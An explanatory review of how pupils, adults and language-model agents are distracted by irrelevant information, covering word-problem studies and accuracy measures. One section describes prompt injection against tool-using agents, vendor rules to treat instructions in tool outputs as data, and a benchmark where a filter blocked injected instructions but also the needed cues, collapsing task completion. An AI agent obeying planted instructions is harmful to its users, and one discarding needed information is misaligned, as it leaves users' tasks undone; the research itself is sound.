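# Distraction by irrelevant information in learners and language model agents

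## What counts as irrelevant information, and what counts as being distracted by it?

In research on problem solving, irrelevant information is anything presented to a solver that the task does not require. Psychologists and teachers have studied its effects mainly through word problems, which are mathematics problems that describe a real or invented situation in words. More recently, computer scientists have run similar tests on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Researchers in both fields call an unneeded item a distractor, whether it is a number, a sentence or an instruction.

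Jiménez and Verschaffel (2014) gave 300 Spanish primary pupils a typical example in *Development of Children's Solutions of Non-Standard Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*. Lorena buys a box of 12 crayons, and her friend Silvia gives her a second box with 3 pens and 9 crayons. How many crayons does Lorena have now? The answer is 21, but a pupil who adds every number gets 24.

The two answers correspond to two ways of solving a word problem, which Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) summarise from earlier research in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*. A careful solver first forms a situation model, a mental picture of what is going on (two boxes, crayons in both, pens in one), and only then chooses a calculation. A solver who uses direct translation skips this step and goes straight from the numbers and keywords to a calculation. This shortcut often works on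 standard problems, which can be solved by applying arithmetic to the given numbers in a straightforward way. It fails on problematic problems, which either have no answer or require some thought about the real situation. For example, if Steve cuts 4 planks of 2.5 metres into 1-metre planks, dividing the total length gives 10, but he will get only 8 because the half-metre offcuts do not join up.

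The crayon problem falls somewhere between the two types. Solving it takes only simple arithmetic and no special knowledge of pens, but using all the given numbers produces the wrong result. Pupils have little reason to expect this. Daroczy, Wolska and colleagues (2015) point out in *Word problems* that textbooks generally imply that every problem has a solution and that every number in it matters, while real-life problems include extra information and sometimes have no solution.

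### Surplus and missing information

A problem with a surplus number can be solved by ignoring that number, but a problem with missing information has no answer, so the solver has to notice the gap and either decline to answer or ask for what is missing. People often confuse the two because calculating with whatever numbers are given produces a wrong answer to both.

The best-known problem without an answer became famous when French researchers gave it to young pupils: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? Pupils who answer "36" may know that the animals have nothing to do with the captain's age. Mathematics educators use the term "suspension of sense-making" for answering a school problem without asking whether the answer makes sense.

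The captain problem lacks the fact needed to answer it and also includes two irrelevant numbers. A less absurd item in Jiménez and Verschaffel's study has the same two faults. Maria has 13 euros, her friend Ana gives her 7 towards a circus ticket, and the question is how much money Ana has now. The problem doesn't say how much Ana started with, and Maria's 13 euros are irrelevant. In a first-grade lesson from the publisher Kendall Hunt, pupils sort stories into those with extra information and those with not enough, and then see that one story can belong in both groups.

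In *Text Editing of Algebraic Word Problems*, Low and Over (1990) used this kind of sorting as a test, asking tenth-grade students to classify algebra problems as having sufficient, missing or irrelevant information. Scores rose with general mathematical ability, even after they controlled for verbal ability. They treated the task as a measure of how well a student understands a problem's structure, because identifying irrelevant information requires knowing what the solution needs. Schema instruction aims to develop the same skill by teaching learners to recognise a problem's structure and fit its quantities to that structure.

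Language models also need a separate test for missing information. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a set of incomplete mathematics problems and found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, failed to ask for what was missing. A model could do badly on this test and still be good at ignoring an irrelevant number. Conversely, a solver that refuses to answer any problem that looks odd would pass the captain problem but fail the crayon problem.

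### Language models, context and agents

Strohmaier and colleagues explain that a language model first splits incoming text, including numbers, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The text available to the model at each step is its context. When someone types in the crayon problem, the 3 enters the context alongside the 12 and the 9, and nothing marks it as unnecessary.

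An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes this process. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, which is an ordinary program. The tool runs and returns a response, called the tool output. The application adds this output to the conversation and calls the model again, and this repeats until the model ends its turn.

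Each tool output becomes part of the agent's context. An agent repairing software may read the README file (the project's introductory notes), code comments, logs and error messages, any of which may contain information it doesn't need for the repair. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) lists outdated documentation, irrelevant instructions and other people's code among the usual clutter. Unlike a pupil, who is given a three-sentence problem that someone has written, an agent collects its own problem text as it works.

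An agent cannot avoid distraction by not reading files, because users tend to state a goal and leave out the details, some of which are in those files. Information that an agent finds in its surroundings and that the task requires is a cue, the counterpart of a distractor.

### Information and instructions, accident and intent

Irrelevant text can be information, such as "The box holds 3 pens", or an instruction, such as "Save a copy of this file". A pupil who misuses irrelevant information gets a sum wrong, but an agent that obeys an irrelevant instruction takes an action in the world. OpenAI notes that some of these actions, like sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

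Anthropic and OpenAI have both written guidance on how their models should treat instructions that appear in the material they read. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside tool results, documents or search results as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions and gives tool outputs no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some to them. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow its guidance.

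However, an agent cannot determine what its task needs from a rule about authority. In one of the tasks that Mavali and colleagues devised, a user wants the missing records in a database recovered. A file that the agent is likely to read contains a note that the database's log is corrupted, that there should be 11 records in all, and that the log needs fixing. The file also contains a line about saving the version number of the operating-system kernel to a file. Both are instructions from a source without authority. The agent should still act on the first, because the user's request depends on it, and ignore the second. An agent therefore has to recognise instructions and also work out whether following them would serve the user.

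Distractors can also be incidental, present by chance and not meant to mislead, or planted by someone who wants the solver or agent to act on them. *Caution for the Environment* (2024), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, deals mainly with incidental distractors. In its main setting, the user and agent are benign, and the environment, which contains promotions and similar content, is "risky but not malicious". The study analyses deliberate misuse of such distractors separately. Among planted distractors, security researchers worry most about prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads to make the agent follow someone other than its user.

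The wording alone may not reveal which kind it is. A README instruction to install an old library could be left over from an earlier version or planted by an attacker. Researchers insert nearly all their distractors on purpose, including those that stand for everyday clutter, so it makes more sense to class a distractor by the situation it imitates. Jiménez and Verschaffel quote the education scholar Gerofsky's remark that extraneous information sometimes goes into a school problem "as a decoy for the unwary", which makes the 3 pens a very mild planted distractor. But a test writer fixes the decoy once and wants to see who falls for it, while an attacker wants the agent to act and can reword the text until some version works. Good results against everyday clutter are therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks.

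### How to measure distraction

The simplest way to measure distraction is to add a distractor to problems a solver can do, without changing the right answers, and see how far its accuracy drops. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's distractibility this way. In one of the paper's illustrations, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. Elsa and Anna have 12 apples together, but a solver that adds the peaches gets 16.

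Shi and colleagues turned 100 base problems into 58,052 test items by inserting different irrelevant sentences, and they counted success in more than one way:

- Micro accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right.
- Macro accuracy is the share of base problems that it gets right in every one of their versions. A model that solves nine versions out of ten of each problem has a micro accuracy of 90% and a macro accuracy of zero.
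- Normalised accuracy is either of these divided by the model's accuracy on the clean problems, so that a model does not lose credit for problems it could never do.

A model's accuracy without distractors can greatly affect how many points it loses when they are added. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 (3B) fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems, while LLaMA 3 8B, which started at 26.4% on a different set, lost only 3.2 points. The paper attributes the small loss to the low starting accuracy. That seems to explain only part of the difference, because the first model kept about 24% of its original accuracy and the second kept about 88%. However, the few problems a weak model can solve may be the easy ones, where distractors do the least harm.

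A distractor's effect also depends on its type. *DAGGER* separates facts about a related entity (say, how many crayons Silvia kept), facts about another attribute (what the crayons cost) and events that change nothing. It finds the first type the most disruptive. Unneeded text can even help. In one *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) experiment, a model had to complete a sentence about the language spoken in Argentina, and its top guesses included "love" and "football". When a sentence stating that Russia's main language is Russian was added first, the guesses moved towards "Spanish". The added sentence counts as a distractor because the task did not need it, but it improved the answer.

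A drop in accuracy also doesn't show what went wrong. Longer text is harder to read, and some people make arithmetic mistakes even without a distractor. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that distractors affected both the reasoning path that models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic, but only the first amounts to using the wrong information. A second measure is therefore the share of errors that use the distractor. On the crayon problem, an answer of 24 shows that the pupil used it. Jiménez and Verschaffel, who disregarded calculation slips, found that 82.7% of the wrong answers came from adding all three numbers.

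A share of errors is hard to interpret without the total number of errors. Pupils got the crayon problem right 57.3% of the time and the circus problem, which had missing information, only 18.3% of the time. Adding all the given numbers accounted for just 39.6% of the errors on the circus problem. But as a proportion of all answers, it was nearly as common on the circus problem (about 32 in 100) as on the crayon problem (about 35 in 100). Most of the gap in accuracy comes from pupils who made other errors, often subtracting or combining the numbers in some other way.

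Some of those pupils had noticed that a number was missing and made one up, for instance by assuming that Ana had started with 7 euros and now had none. Jiménez and Verschaffel marked this as an error. Strohmaier and colleagues, who scored language models on unanswerable problems, accepted answers in which the model assumed the missing information. A child and a model could so give much the same reply and receive opposite marks, which is a reason to be wary of comparing percentages from the two literatures.

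With models, researchers can look inside the program for signs of distraction. *Lost in the Noise (2026)* measured attention, the weight a model places on each earlier token when producing the next one, and found that attention to the distractor was much higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is consistent with the model using the irrelevant text but doesn't prove it, because, according to the paper, a model may also attend to a distractor in order to set it aside.

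A further difficulty with agents is that they can finish the task and also obey the distractor, so their accuracy doesn't drop. Mavali and colleagues therefore design distractors that leave a trace when obeyed, such as a new file, and check for it afterwards. They count only the runs in which the distractor appeared in the agent's context, since an agent that never saw it had no chance to resist it.

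Even that is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 tasks, and each task depends on one cue in a file. The agents do every task twice, once with a clean file and once with a distractor next to the cue.

| Agent | Tasks finished, clean file | Tasks finished, distractor added | Drop | Distractors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything it reads | 90 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
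| Ignores everything it reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows mostly what the task needs | 90 | 87 | 3 | 4 |

The second agent is useless, but anyone who looked only at the last two columns would choose it. A pupil who hands in a blank sheet would do equally well by this standard, because extra numbers in the problem can't lower the score. Mavali and colleagues therefore multiply the rate of cue use by the rate of resistance to distractors, so that a zero on either gives an overall score of zero.

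Real systems can come close to the second row. When Mavali and colleagues put a prompt-injection filter in front of GPT-5.4 mini, the rate at which the model acted on distractors fell from 0.65 to 0.03. The share of tasks it completed also fell, from 0.36 to 0.01, because the filter removed the cues along with the distractors.

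## How often do people use numbers they should ignore?

### The captain and the shepherd

Writers on this subject usually start with the captain problem, and many of them get its figures wrong. The original report is *Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?* (1980), by the elementary-school team at the IREM of Grenoble, a French institute for research on mathematics teaching. The team had all assumed that children check whether the information in a problem fits the question. To test this, one member gave 97 pupils in the French equivalent of Grades 2 and 3 a problem that mentions 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asks for the captain's age. Of these pupils, 76 (78%) used the numbers to give an age.

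The team then wrote six more absurd problems and gave them to 13 classes. In one, the speaker has 4 lollipops in one pocket and 9 caramels in the other, and asks how old their father is. Each problem ended by asking what the pupil thought of it, so the team could separate pupils who answered without hesitation from those who answered but found the problem odd.

| Response | Grades 2–3 (171 pupils) | Grades 4–5 (118 pupils) |
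|---|---|---|
| Gave an age, expressed no doubt | 127 (74%) | 23 (19%) |
| Gave an age, expressed doubt | 16 (9%) | 13 (11%) |
| Said the question had no answer | 20 (12%) | 74 (63%) |
| Commented without considering the data | 0 | 5 (4%) |
| Handed in a blank sheet | 8 (5%) | 3 (3%) |

With the doubters included, 84% of the younger pupils and 31% of the older ones gave an age. The Grenoble team summarized the results as about three-quarters and about a third, which seems to include the doubters only in the second figure.

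Later accounts differ more from the original. Jiménez and Verschaffel, citing a 1985 book by Stella Baruk, give 88% for Grades 1–2 and 38% for Grades 3–4. The grades are a year too low, and neither percentage appears in the original. The percentages may have come from counting every pupil who didn't say the question had no answer, including those who left the sheet blank, because that gives 88% and 37%. DZLM's *Wissen Sie, wie alt der Kapitän ist?*, a German poster for teachers, reports that all 76 pupils in the first group answered "36 years", but the original reports only that they used the numbers.

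The shepherd problem, which asks how old a shepherd is if there are 125 sheep and 5 dogs in the flock, has a similar history. People in the United States usually credit it to the psychologist Kurt Reusser, because *How Old Is the Shepherd?* (Merseth, 1993) cited a 1986 conference paper of his for the claim that three out of four schoolchildren give a numerical answer. Merseth mentioned no sample size or grade. But the problem is the second of the six from Grenoble, where 74% of the younger pupils gave an age without expressing doubt. The Colorado Department of Education traces the result to the French institute.

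Merseth also quotes a child who rejects 130 and 120 as too big, then tries 125 ÷ 5 and accepts 25, saying "That works!" The Grenoble team had published nearly the same reasoning 13 years earlier, from a Grade 4 pupil who sounded much less sure. That pupil chose division first, and explained that the other results were too big only after the teacher asked what adding and subtracting would have given. The pupil then added that 25 might not be right.

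It would therefore be a mistake to count the captain and shepherd problems as two independent findings without more evidence. Reusser may have had his own data, since Jiménez and Verschaffel say he reported similar results for the captain problem in 1988. *How Old Is the Shepherd* describes an informal repeat from 2013, in which Kaplinsky asked 32 American eighth-graders the shepherd question and three-quarters gave a number. One student calculated 120, said there wasn't enough information, and then guessed 90.

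Pupils answer some absurd problems more readily than others. The Grenoble team gave two problems in a row to a class of 28 pupils. In the first, a boat carries 36 sheep, 10 fall into the water, and the question is the captain's age. In the second, a classroom has 7 rows of 4 tables, and the question is the teacher's age. Nine pupils said they couldn't solve the first problem but then answered the second. One of them, Peter, called the second "less stupid". Both calculations give a believable age (26 and 28), so the size of the answer can't explain the difference. Perhaps tables seem more related to a teacher than sheep do to a captain.

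These problems have no answer, however, so pupils may use the numbers because they have nothing else to go on. That explanation doesn't apply when the problem states the age. *Kinder und Mathematik*, a German book on how children think about mathematics, describes a third-grade class that was asked the age of a 27-year-old shepherd with 25 sheep and 10 goats. Every pupil calculated an answer. In a similar test by Christoph Selter, which Jiménez and Verschaffel summarise, about half of the third-graders did so.

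### Pupils from Grade 1 to Grade 6

Jiménez and Verschaffel studied which beliefs about word problems mislead pupils most, and how this changes with age. They interviewed 50 pupils from each of the six primary grades at one Spanish school, excluding children who received special educational support. An interviewer read each problem aloud, and the child gave an answer and explained it. All the numbers were below 20 to keep the arithmetic easy.

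Each of the four main problems breaks one belief:

- The circus problem, which lacks a number, breaks the belief that every problem has a solution.
- In the chewing-gum problem, Lucía buys a bag of 14 pieces, a few of them mint, and then 8 more mint pieces. How many mint pieces does she have? Since "a few" could be several numbers, this breaks the belief that there is only one correct answer.
- In the sheep problem, a shepherd with 17 sheep buys 8 goats. How many sheep does he have now? The answer is in the text, which breaks the belief that a problem always requires a calculation.
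- The crayon problem, with its 3 pens, breaks the belief that a solver must use all the numbers.

Two ordinary subtraction problems were mixed in with these. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Grade | Circus | Chewing gum | Sheep | Crayons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 34 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 26 | 32 |
| 3 | 18 | 30 | 36 | 48 |
| 4 | 30 | 36 | 62 | 70 |
| 5 | 22 | 50 | 72 | 78 |
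| 6 | 34 | 48 | 60 | 82 |
| All | 18.3 | 30.3 | 45.7 | 57.3 |

About two-thirds of first-graders and nearly one in five sixth-graders got the crayon problem wrong. Of all the children, 34.7% solved none of the four problems and 12% solved all of them. Pupils in the upper three grades did significantly better than those in the lower three, but the differences between grades within each group were not significant.

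Older children may not do better on every problem of this kind. In a 1983 study that Jiménez and Verschaffel also summarise, Hendrik Radatz found that the share of children who tried to solve captain-type problems rose from 10% in kindergarten to 60% in Grade 4. In Grenoble, by contrast, the older pupils were much more willing to say that there was no answer.

Jiménez and Verschaffel conclude that the belief in using all the numbers is the weakest of the four they tested, because the crayon problem was the easiest. But they tested each belief with a single problem, so the ranking could reflect the stories they chose. The sheep problem also contains a number to ignore, the 8 goats. Children added all the numbers in about 43% of their answers to it (79.2% of the errors), compared with about 35% on the crayon problem. So the same children used an irrelevant number more often on the problem where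 ignoring it left nothing to calculate.

### Adults

Adults make this error too. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) asked 102 people how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box measuring 3 feet on each side. Of these, 54% multiplied the sides and answered 27, while 26% answered zero.

Their three main studies had 3,193 participants in total and were preregistered (the plans were published before data collection). In the chips problem, people must work out how much Joey spends in total when he buys a pack of chips at a store where water costs $3, chips cost $1 and gum costs $2. The answer is $1, but some people add all three prices and say $6.

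In the first study, 1,794 people each solved one of three problems, with either easy or harder numbers. On the chips problem, 23% added up the easy prices, and 37% added up the harder ones ($1.05, $0.75 and $1.70). In the second problem, which resembles the one about sheep and goats, Billy has some pens and gives away some pencils, and people are asked how many pens he has left. With 4 pens and 2 pencils, 10% of people subtracted, but with 28 pens and 9 pencils, 27% did. On the third problem, about packing toilet paper into boxes and crates, the mistake was to do an extra division, and the error rate rose from 7% to 24% with the harder numbers. These needless calculations made up 91% of all wrong answers.

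A very easy sum may make people suspect a trick and reread the question, which could explain why they do more unnecessary work when the work is harder. In their second study, Lawson and colleagues tested this by having 602 people choose the three prices themselves from menus of round or awkward numbers, so that the prices would seem less like a trap. They then asked people how they had solved the problem. Again, more people added the awkward prices (68%) than the round ones (53%).

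The answers to the follow-up questions don't support the trick explanation. The two groups reported reading the first sentence about equally often, 1.58 times with round prices and 1.62 times with awkward ones. Among those who had reread it, 73% of the round-price group and 65% of the awkward-price group gave suspicion of a trick as a reason. The difference is not significant.

Across both groups, though, 62% of the people who answered correctly said they reread because they suspected a trick, compared with 22% of those who added the prices. Suspicion may have made people more careful, or they may have become suspicious because they had noticed that Joey bought only chips. The self-reports were collected afterwards, so they can't show which came first.

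The third study checked whether people could do the sums. Some of its 797 participants solved the usual chips problem, and others solved a version in which Joey buys all three items, so adding all three prices is correct. Across eight sets of prices, 86% to 98% of people got the second version right. On the usual version, accuracy was 66% with the easiest prices and 41% with the hardest, so most of the errors on that version came from adding prices that didn't matter.

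Harder sums do not always lead to more errors. When Lawson and colleagues used even more awkward prices ($3.13, $2.43 and $7.26), accuracy rose to 63%, above the 58% for the easiest prices in the same comparison. They suggest that a very difficult sum may prompt people to look at the question again. Of nine further problems they tried, seven showed more needless calculation with harder numbers, but only three showed statistically significant effects on both correct answers and needless calculations. They expect most problems to show no such effect.

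The basic error is better established than the effect of difficulty, but its frequency differed a lot between the two studies. With easy prices, 23% of people added all three in the first study and 53% in the second. The studies recruited people through different websites, and Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the prices may have made people want to use them. All the participants were online volunteers working for small payments, who may not be typical of adults in general.

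### Dutch pupils and the extra number

The strongest evidence that an irrelevant number can be nearly harmless comes from a study in the Netherlands, *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems on Language* (Hickendorff, 2021). In two sessions about a week apart, 444 pupils in Grades 3 to 6 solved 48 written arithmetic problems. Some were word problems with only the necessary numbers, and others were closely matched but included one unnecessary number.

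In one example, 684 contestants from 10 countries enter a cycling race, 248 drop out, and the solver has to find how many finish. The standard version doesn't mention the number of countries. In a two-step example, Linda works 4 days at 37 euros a day and then buys a box of 3 DVDs for 24 euros, and the solver has to find how much money she has left. The extra number is the 3.

Hickendorff expected the extra number to make the problems harder, especially for younger pupils. Average scores fell from 48.8% to 45.0% on one-step problems and from 35.6% to 32.2% on two-step problems, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. She concluded that the extra numbers did not hinder the pupils.

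That conclusion is a little too strong. Scores were lower with the extra number in all four grades, on both one-step and two-step problems. The statistical test could also have missed a small effect. In one of her analyses, even the 13-point gap between standard one-step and two-step problems was not significant, although it was in a larger analysis. Her results are compatible with no effect, but a small loss seems more likely.

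Even so, the pupils kept about nine-tenths of their accuracy on both one-step and two-step problems. Low starting scores can hide distraction, but they don't fully explain this small loss. The sixth-graders did well on the standard one-step problems and fell only from 75.6% to 73.1%. They lost more on two-step problems, falling from 64.1% to 58.1%. Hickendorff did not report how many wrong answers used the extra number, so we can't tell from her results how often pupils tried to use it.

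She suggests that Dutch pupils may be used to a wider variety of word problems than pupils elsewhere. The wording of the problems may also matter.

### Which numbers tempt people?

The table compares four of the problems. Three of the figures show how often people used the irrelevant numbers. The figure for the cycling race instead shows how much accuracy fell, averaged over all the one-step problems in that study.

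| Problem | Irrelevant numbers | Similar to the relevant ones? | Any calculation needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Prices of water and gum | Yes, all are prices | No | 23–37% of adults added them (first study) |
| Sheep | 8 goats | Yes, all are farm animals | No | About 43% of pupils added them |
| Crayons | 3 pens | Yes, all are things to write or draw with | Yes | About 35% of pupils added them |
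| Cycling race | 10 countries | No | Yes | Accuracy fell by 3.8 points |

Two features seem to make an irrelevant number tempting to use. First, it measures the same sort of thing as the relevant numbers, so combining them gives a sensible-looking total. For example, pens and crayons can be added to get the number of things in a box, but subtracting 10 countries from 684 cyclists gives nothing meaningful. Second, it gives the solver something to calculate when the correct answer needs no calculation. This is an inference from comparing the wording of problems in different studies, none of which tested both features together.

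Some direct evidence for the first feature comes from a 1993 study summarised by Jiménez and Verschaffel. Littlefield and Rieser gave fifth-graders problems with irrelevant information that was more or less similar to the relevant information. In one problem with dissimilar information, Anthony runs 12 miles and then 9 miles, while Shelley sells 15 quarts of lemonade and gives away 8 quarts of ice water. The problem is to work out how far Anthony ran. Pupils generally found irrelevant information easier to spot when it was dissimilar. Pupils who were good at mathematics got about 95% right, and weaker pupils about 65%.

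A version of the chips problem with letters suggests that an attractive combination can sway people even without numbers. Joey buys only chips, which have a C on the front, while the Altoids have an A and the Twix a T. Lawson and colleagues asked what he sees when he looks down at home, and 34% of people answered "cat". When they changed the order so that the letters spelled "cta", only 3% gave that answer.

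The DVD problem fits the inference less well. "3 DVDs for 24 euros" could easily lead a pupil to multiply 3 by 24, but scores on the two-step problems fell by about as much as scores on the one-step problems. The studies also differ in much more than wording. The Spanish children answered aloud in interviews and worked with small numbers, while the Dutch children wrote their answers and often had to calculate with three-digit numbers. The position of the extra number probably doesn't explain the difference, because both the 3 pens and the 10 countries come between the two numbers that matter.

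A better test would keep the cycling race and replace the 10 countries with 10 motorcyclists riding alongside the contestants. If the same pupils then lost many more points, the likely reason would be the extra number's similarity to the relevant ones. If they didn't, differences in the pupils' schooling would become a more plausible explanation for the Dutch results.

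## Why do learners treat every number as one to use?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations. One is that school has taught pupils to expect every number in a word problem to matter. Another is direct translation, in which pupils never work out what each number refers to. The third is that some pupils may have trouble suppressing information, so an irrelevant number gets into the calculation even though they could have said it didn't belong.

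A wrong answer alone is consistent with any of these explanations. A pupil who says that Lorena has 24 crayons may have assumed that the 3 pens must count for something, may not have noticed that they were pens, or may have noticed but forgotten while adding. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to look at who makes the error and what makes it more common. Two relevant abilities are working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and inhibition, the ability to block out irrelevant information or hold back a habitual response.

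| Explanation | Who should make the error most? | What should affect how often they make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expectation | Pupils who have mostly seen problems in which every number matters | Whether the problem looks like school mathematics |
| Direct translation | Pupils who attend mainly to numbers and keywords | Misleading keywords, and extra numbers more than extra words |
| Trouble suppressing information | Pupils with weak working memory or inhibition | The amount of irrelevant material, whether numbers or words |

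### What school teaches pupils to expect

The French mathematics educator Guy Brousseau used the term "didactic contract" for the unspoken expectations between a teacher and a class. Pupils trust the teacher to set problems they can solve, and they understand that they are expected to produce an answer. Alan Schoenfeld, writing about American classrooms, and Verschaffel, Greer and De Corte, in their book *Making Sense of Word Problems* (2000), also saw the suspension of sense-making as something pupils learn at school. On this view, a child who calculates the captain's age is following what Hickendorff, quoting earlier work, calls "the rules of the game of word problem solving", rather than misunderstanding the situation.

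Given their textbooks, learners reasonably expect to use every number. Daroczy and colleagues add that teachers, like pupils, tend to leave real-world knowledge out of their solutions, so a pupil who raised an objection might get little encouragement.

If lessons create the expectation, it should strengthen with more schooling, but the evidence on age is mixed. Older pupils did better in Grenoble and in Spain, while Radatz found more attempts at captain-type problems in Grade 4 than in kindergarten. Pupils might first learn the rule and later learn its exceptions, so the expectation would strengthen and then weaken. But because this explanation could fit an increase with age, a decrease or both, none of these patterns supports it much.

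Changing the setting is a more direct test. For *I added the numbers, it's math!*, Molina, Strohmaier and Reiss (2018) gave captain problems to 48 third- and fourth-graders at a bilingual school in Berlin. In one problem, Marko has 150 friends and Lukas has 23, they give a party together, and the question is how many songs they would sing. One class of 24 took the test in a mathematics lesson, with equations on the cover and the title "mathematical test". The other class of 24 took it in a language lesson, with puzzle pieces on the cover and the title "problem solving test".

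Pupils in the mathematics class gave calculated answers to an average of 2.87 of the five captain problems, compared with 2.33 in the language class. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant. With so few pupils, the results are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about half an answer fewer in the mathematics class to one and a half more.

The change of setting was also rather weak. In both classes, ordinary mathematics problems alternated with the captain problems, and the researcher told the pupils not to leave any question blank. A child in the language lesson could easily have concluded that this was a mathematics test. Only one class took the test in each setting, so even a clear difference might have been due to the children or their teachers rather than the setting. Because captain problems have no answer, they also test the belief that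 every problem has a solution at least as much as the belief that every number matters.

In group interviews afterwards, one pupil in the mathematics class said they had written a number because "you said is math test and we have to answer every question". A pupil in the language class had added the numbers, suspected the answer was wrong, and put a question mark next to it. Both seem to have calculated because they thought the test required it.

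The pupil whose remark became the paper's title, by contrast, admitted to not really thinking while adding the numbers, and saw what was wrong as soon as the researcher read the problem aloud. This looks more like failing to picture the situation than obeying a rule. Only about five or six children spoke in each published extract, so the extracts show that both kinds of pupil exist but not how common each is.

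### The shortcut past the situation

A careful solver turns the situation model into a mathematical model before calculating. Hickendorff gives the example of 136 people at a party who split into groups of four to play a game. The solver pictures the crowd dividing into fours, turns this into the mathematical model 136 ÷ 4, and calculates that there are 34 groups.

Solvers normally leave out irrelevant numbers when they turn the situation model into a mathematical model. Suppose the party also had 12 balloons. The solver would picture the balloons but leave them out of the expression, because they play no part in dividing the guests. A solver who uses direct translation sees a word like "distributed", chooses division and looks for numbers to divide. This gives the same answer with less effort when there are no balloons, but the balloons add a third number, and the solver has no situation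 model to show which two to divide.

Hickendorff suggests that this shortcut, direct translation, may become more common with experience, so it is not only a habit of weak pupils. By the end of primary school, pupils have met so many similar problems that they can recognise the type from a few words and fill in the numbers. In one problem, Brian lives 17 kilometres from school, Sylvia lives 8 kilometres from school, and pupils have to work out how far apart they live. Experienced pupils tend to subtract and answer 9, without considering that Brian and Sylvia might live on opposite sides of the school.

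Researchers detect the shortcut with problems in which a keyword suggests the wrong calculation. In an example from *The consistency effect depends on markedness* (van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues, 2009), a bottle of wine costs 7 euros at Aldi and 2 euros more at Boni, so four bottles from Boni cost 36 euros. If the problem instead says that the 7 euros at Aldi is 2 euros more than the price at Boni, a bottle costs 5 euros at Boni and four cost 20. A solver who adds whenever the text contains "more" will answer 36 both times.

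In a 1995 study summarised by van der Schoot and colleagues, Hegarty, Mayer and Monk used such problems to compare undergraduates who made errors on the misleading versions with those who did not. The successful students relied more on a mental model of the situation, while the unsuccessful ones picked out the numbers and keywords and based their calculations on those.

Van der Schoot and colleagues tested whether the same was true of children. From 60 Dutch pupils aged 10 to 12, they selected the 20 who made the fewest errors on word problems and the 20 who made the most, and tracked the children's eye movements. When a misleading problem used "more than", the weaker solvers reread the important parts more than they did on a straightforward problem, and made no more errors than usual. When the misleading phrase was "less than", which is harder to process, they did no extra rereading and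 made more errors.

The weaker children could therefore form a model of the situation, but only when the wording was easy enough. This suggests that direct translation is partly a response to difficult text and not a fixed trait of some pupils. Direct translation also requires little working memory, and the weaker group had less working memory as well as poorer reading comprehension. A pupil struggling to hold three sentences in mind may translate directly because it is the only method they can manage.

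Many pupils also learn the shortcut from their teachers. Schwartz (2023), in *Why Word Problems Are Such a Struggle for Students*, describes charts on lesson-sharing sites that tell children which words signal which operation. She also reports that in 2022 Sarah Powell, a special-education researcher, and her colleagues analysed more than 200 word problems from two standardised American tests for elementary and middle schools. Following the keywords would have led to the right operation on less than half of the single-step problems and less than 10% of the multi-step ones.

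This count measures how well the keyword strategy would work on those tests, not how many pupils use it. It seems to conflict with the review by Daroczy and colleagues, who say that textbook keywords usually agree with the correct solution. Both can be true if textbooks are more predictable than tests. In that case, pupils would practise the shortcut on problems where it works and then use it in exams where it often fails.

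In *How Keywords Impact Word-Problem Performance*, Hardy, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave 112 third-graders four problems containing the word "more". Most pupils wrote a correct equation for the two problems in which "more" matched the required operation, but fewer did so for the two in which it did not. Pupils with mathematics difficulties did worst on the misleading problems, particularly if they were also learning in a second language. Other everyday words can mislead in the same way. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* gives the example of a man who spent 74 euros and has 23 left. "Spent" suggests subtraction, but the solver has to add to find how much he had at first.

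None of these examples contains an irrelevant number. Cindy Cliche, a mathematics coordinator in Tennessee, told Schwartz that first-graders are "number pluckers", who take whatever numbers they see and add or subtract them. But in her example, a problem about bunnies, both numbers mattered and the children combined them the wrong way. The keyword studies therefore show that pupils take a shortcut that would make them prone to using irrelevant numbers, but they don't show that it causes this error.

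Studies that add unneeded information to problems come closer to answering this question. Muth (1992), in *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, found that such information lowered the accuracy of 140 eighth-graders. Ng (2019), in the first of three studies in *Inhibition and math problem solving in the primary school years*, gave 134 eleven-year-olds problems with no irrelevant information, one piece or three pieces, either numerical or purely verbal. Only the extra numbers made the problems harder, and three did no more harm than one.

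Extra words did no harm, which is what direct translation predicts, because a solver looking for numbers and keywords will pass over most other details. This result also fits the belief that every number matters, since pupils don't believe the same of every adjective. It fits less well with the idea that pupils have trouble suppressing information. If irrelevant material got in the way simply by occupying the mind, a few extra facts in words should have caused some difficulty too, and three extra numbers should have caused more mistakes than one.

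### Trouble suppressing information

In a word problem, suppression can mean holding back a familiar strategy or keeping an irrelevant fact out of mind. *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* describes evidence of the first kind. In one problem, Bill has 20 marbles, five more than John, and the solver must find how many John has. To subtract correctly, the solver has to resist the rule "add if more, subtract if less".

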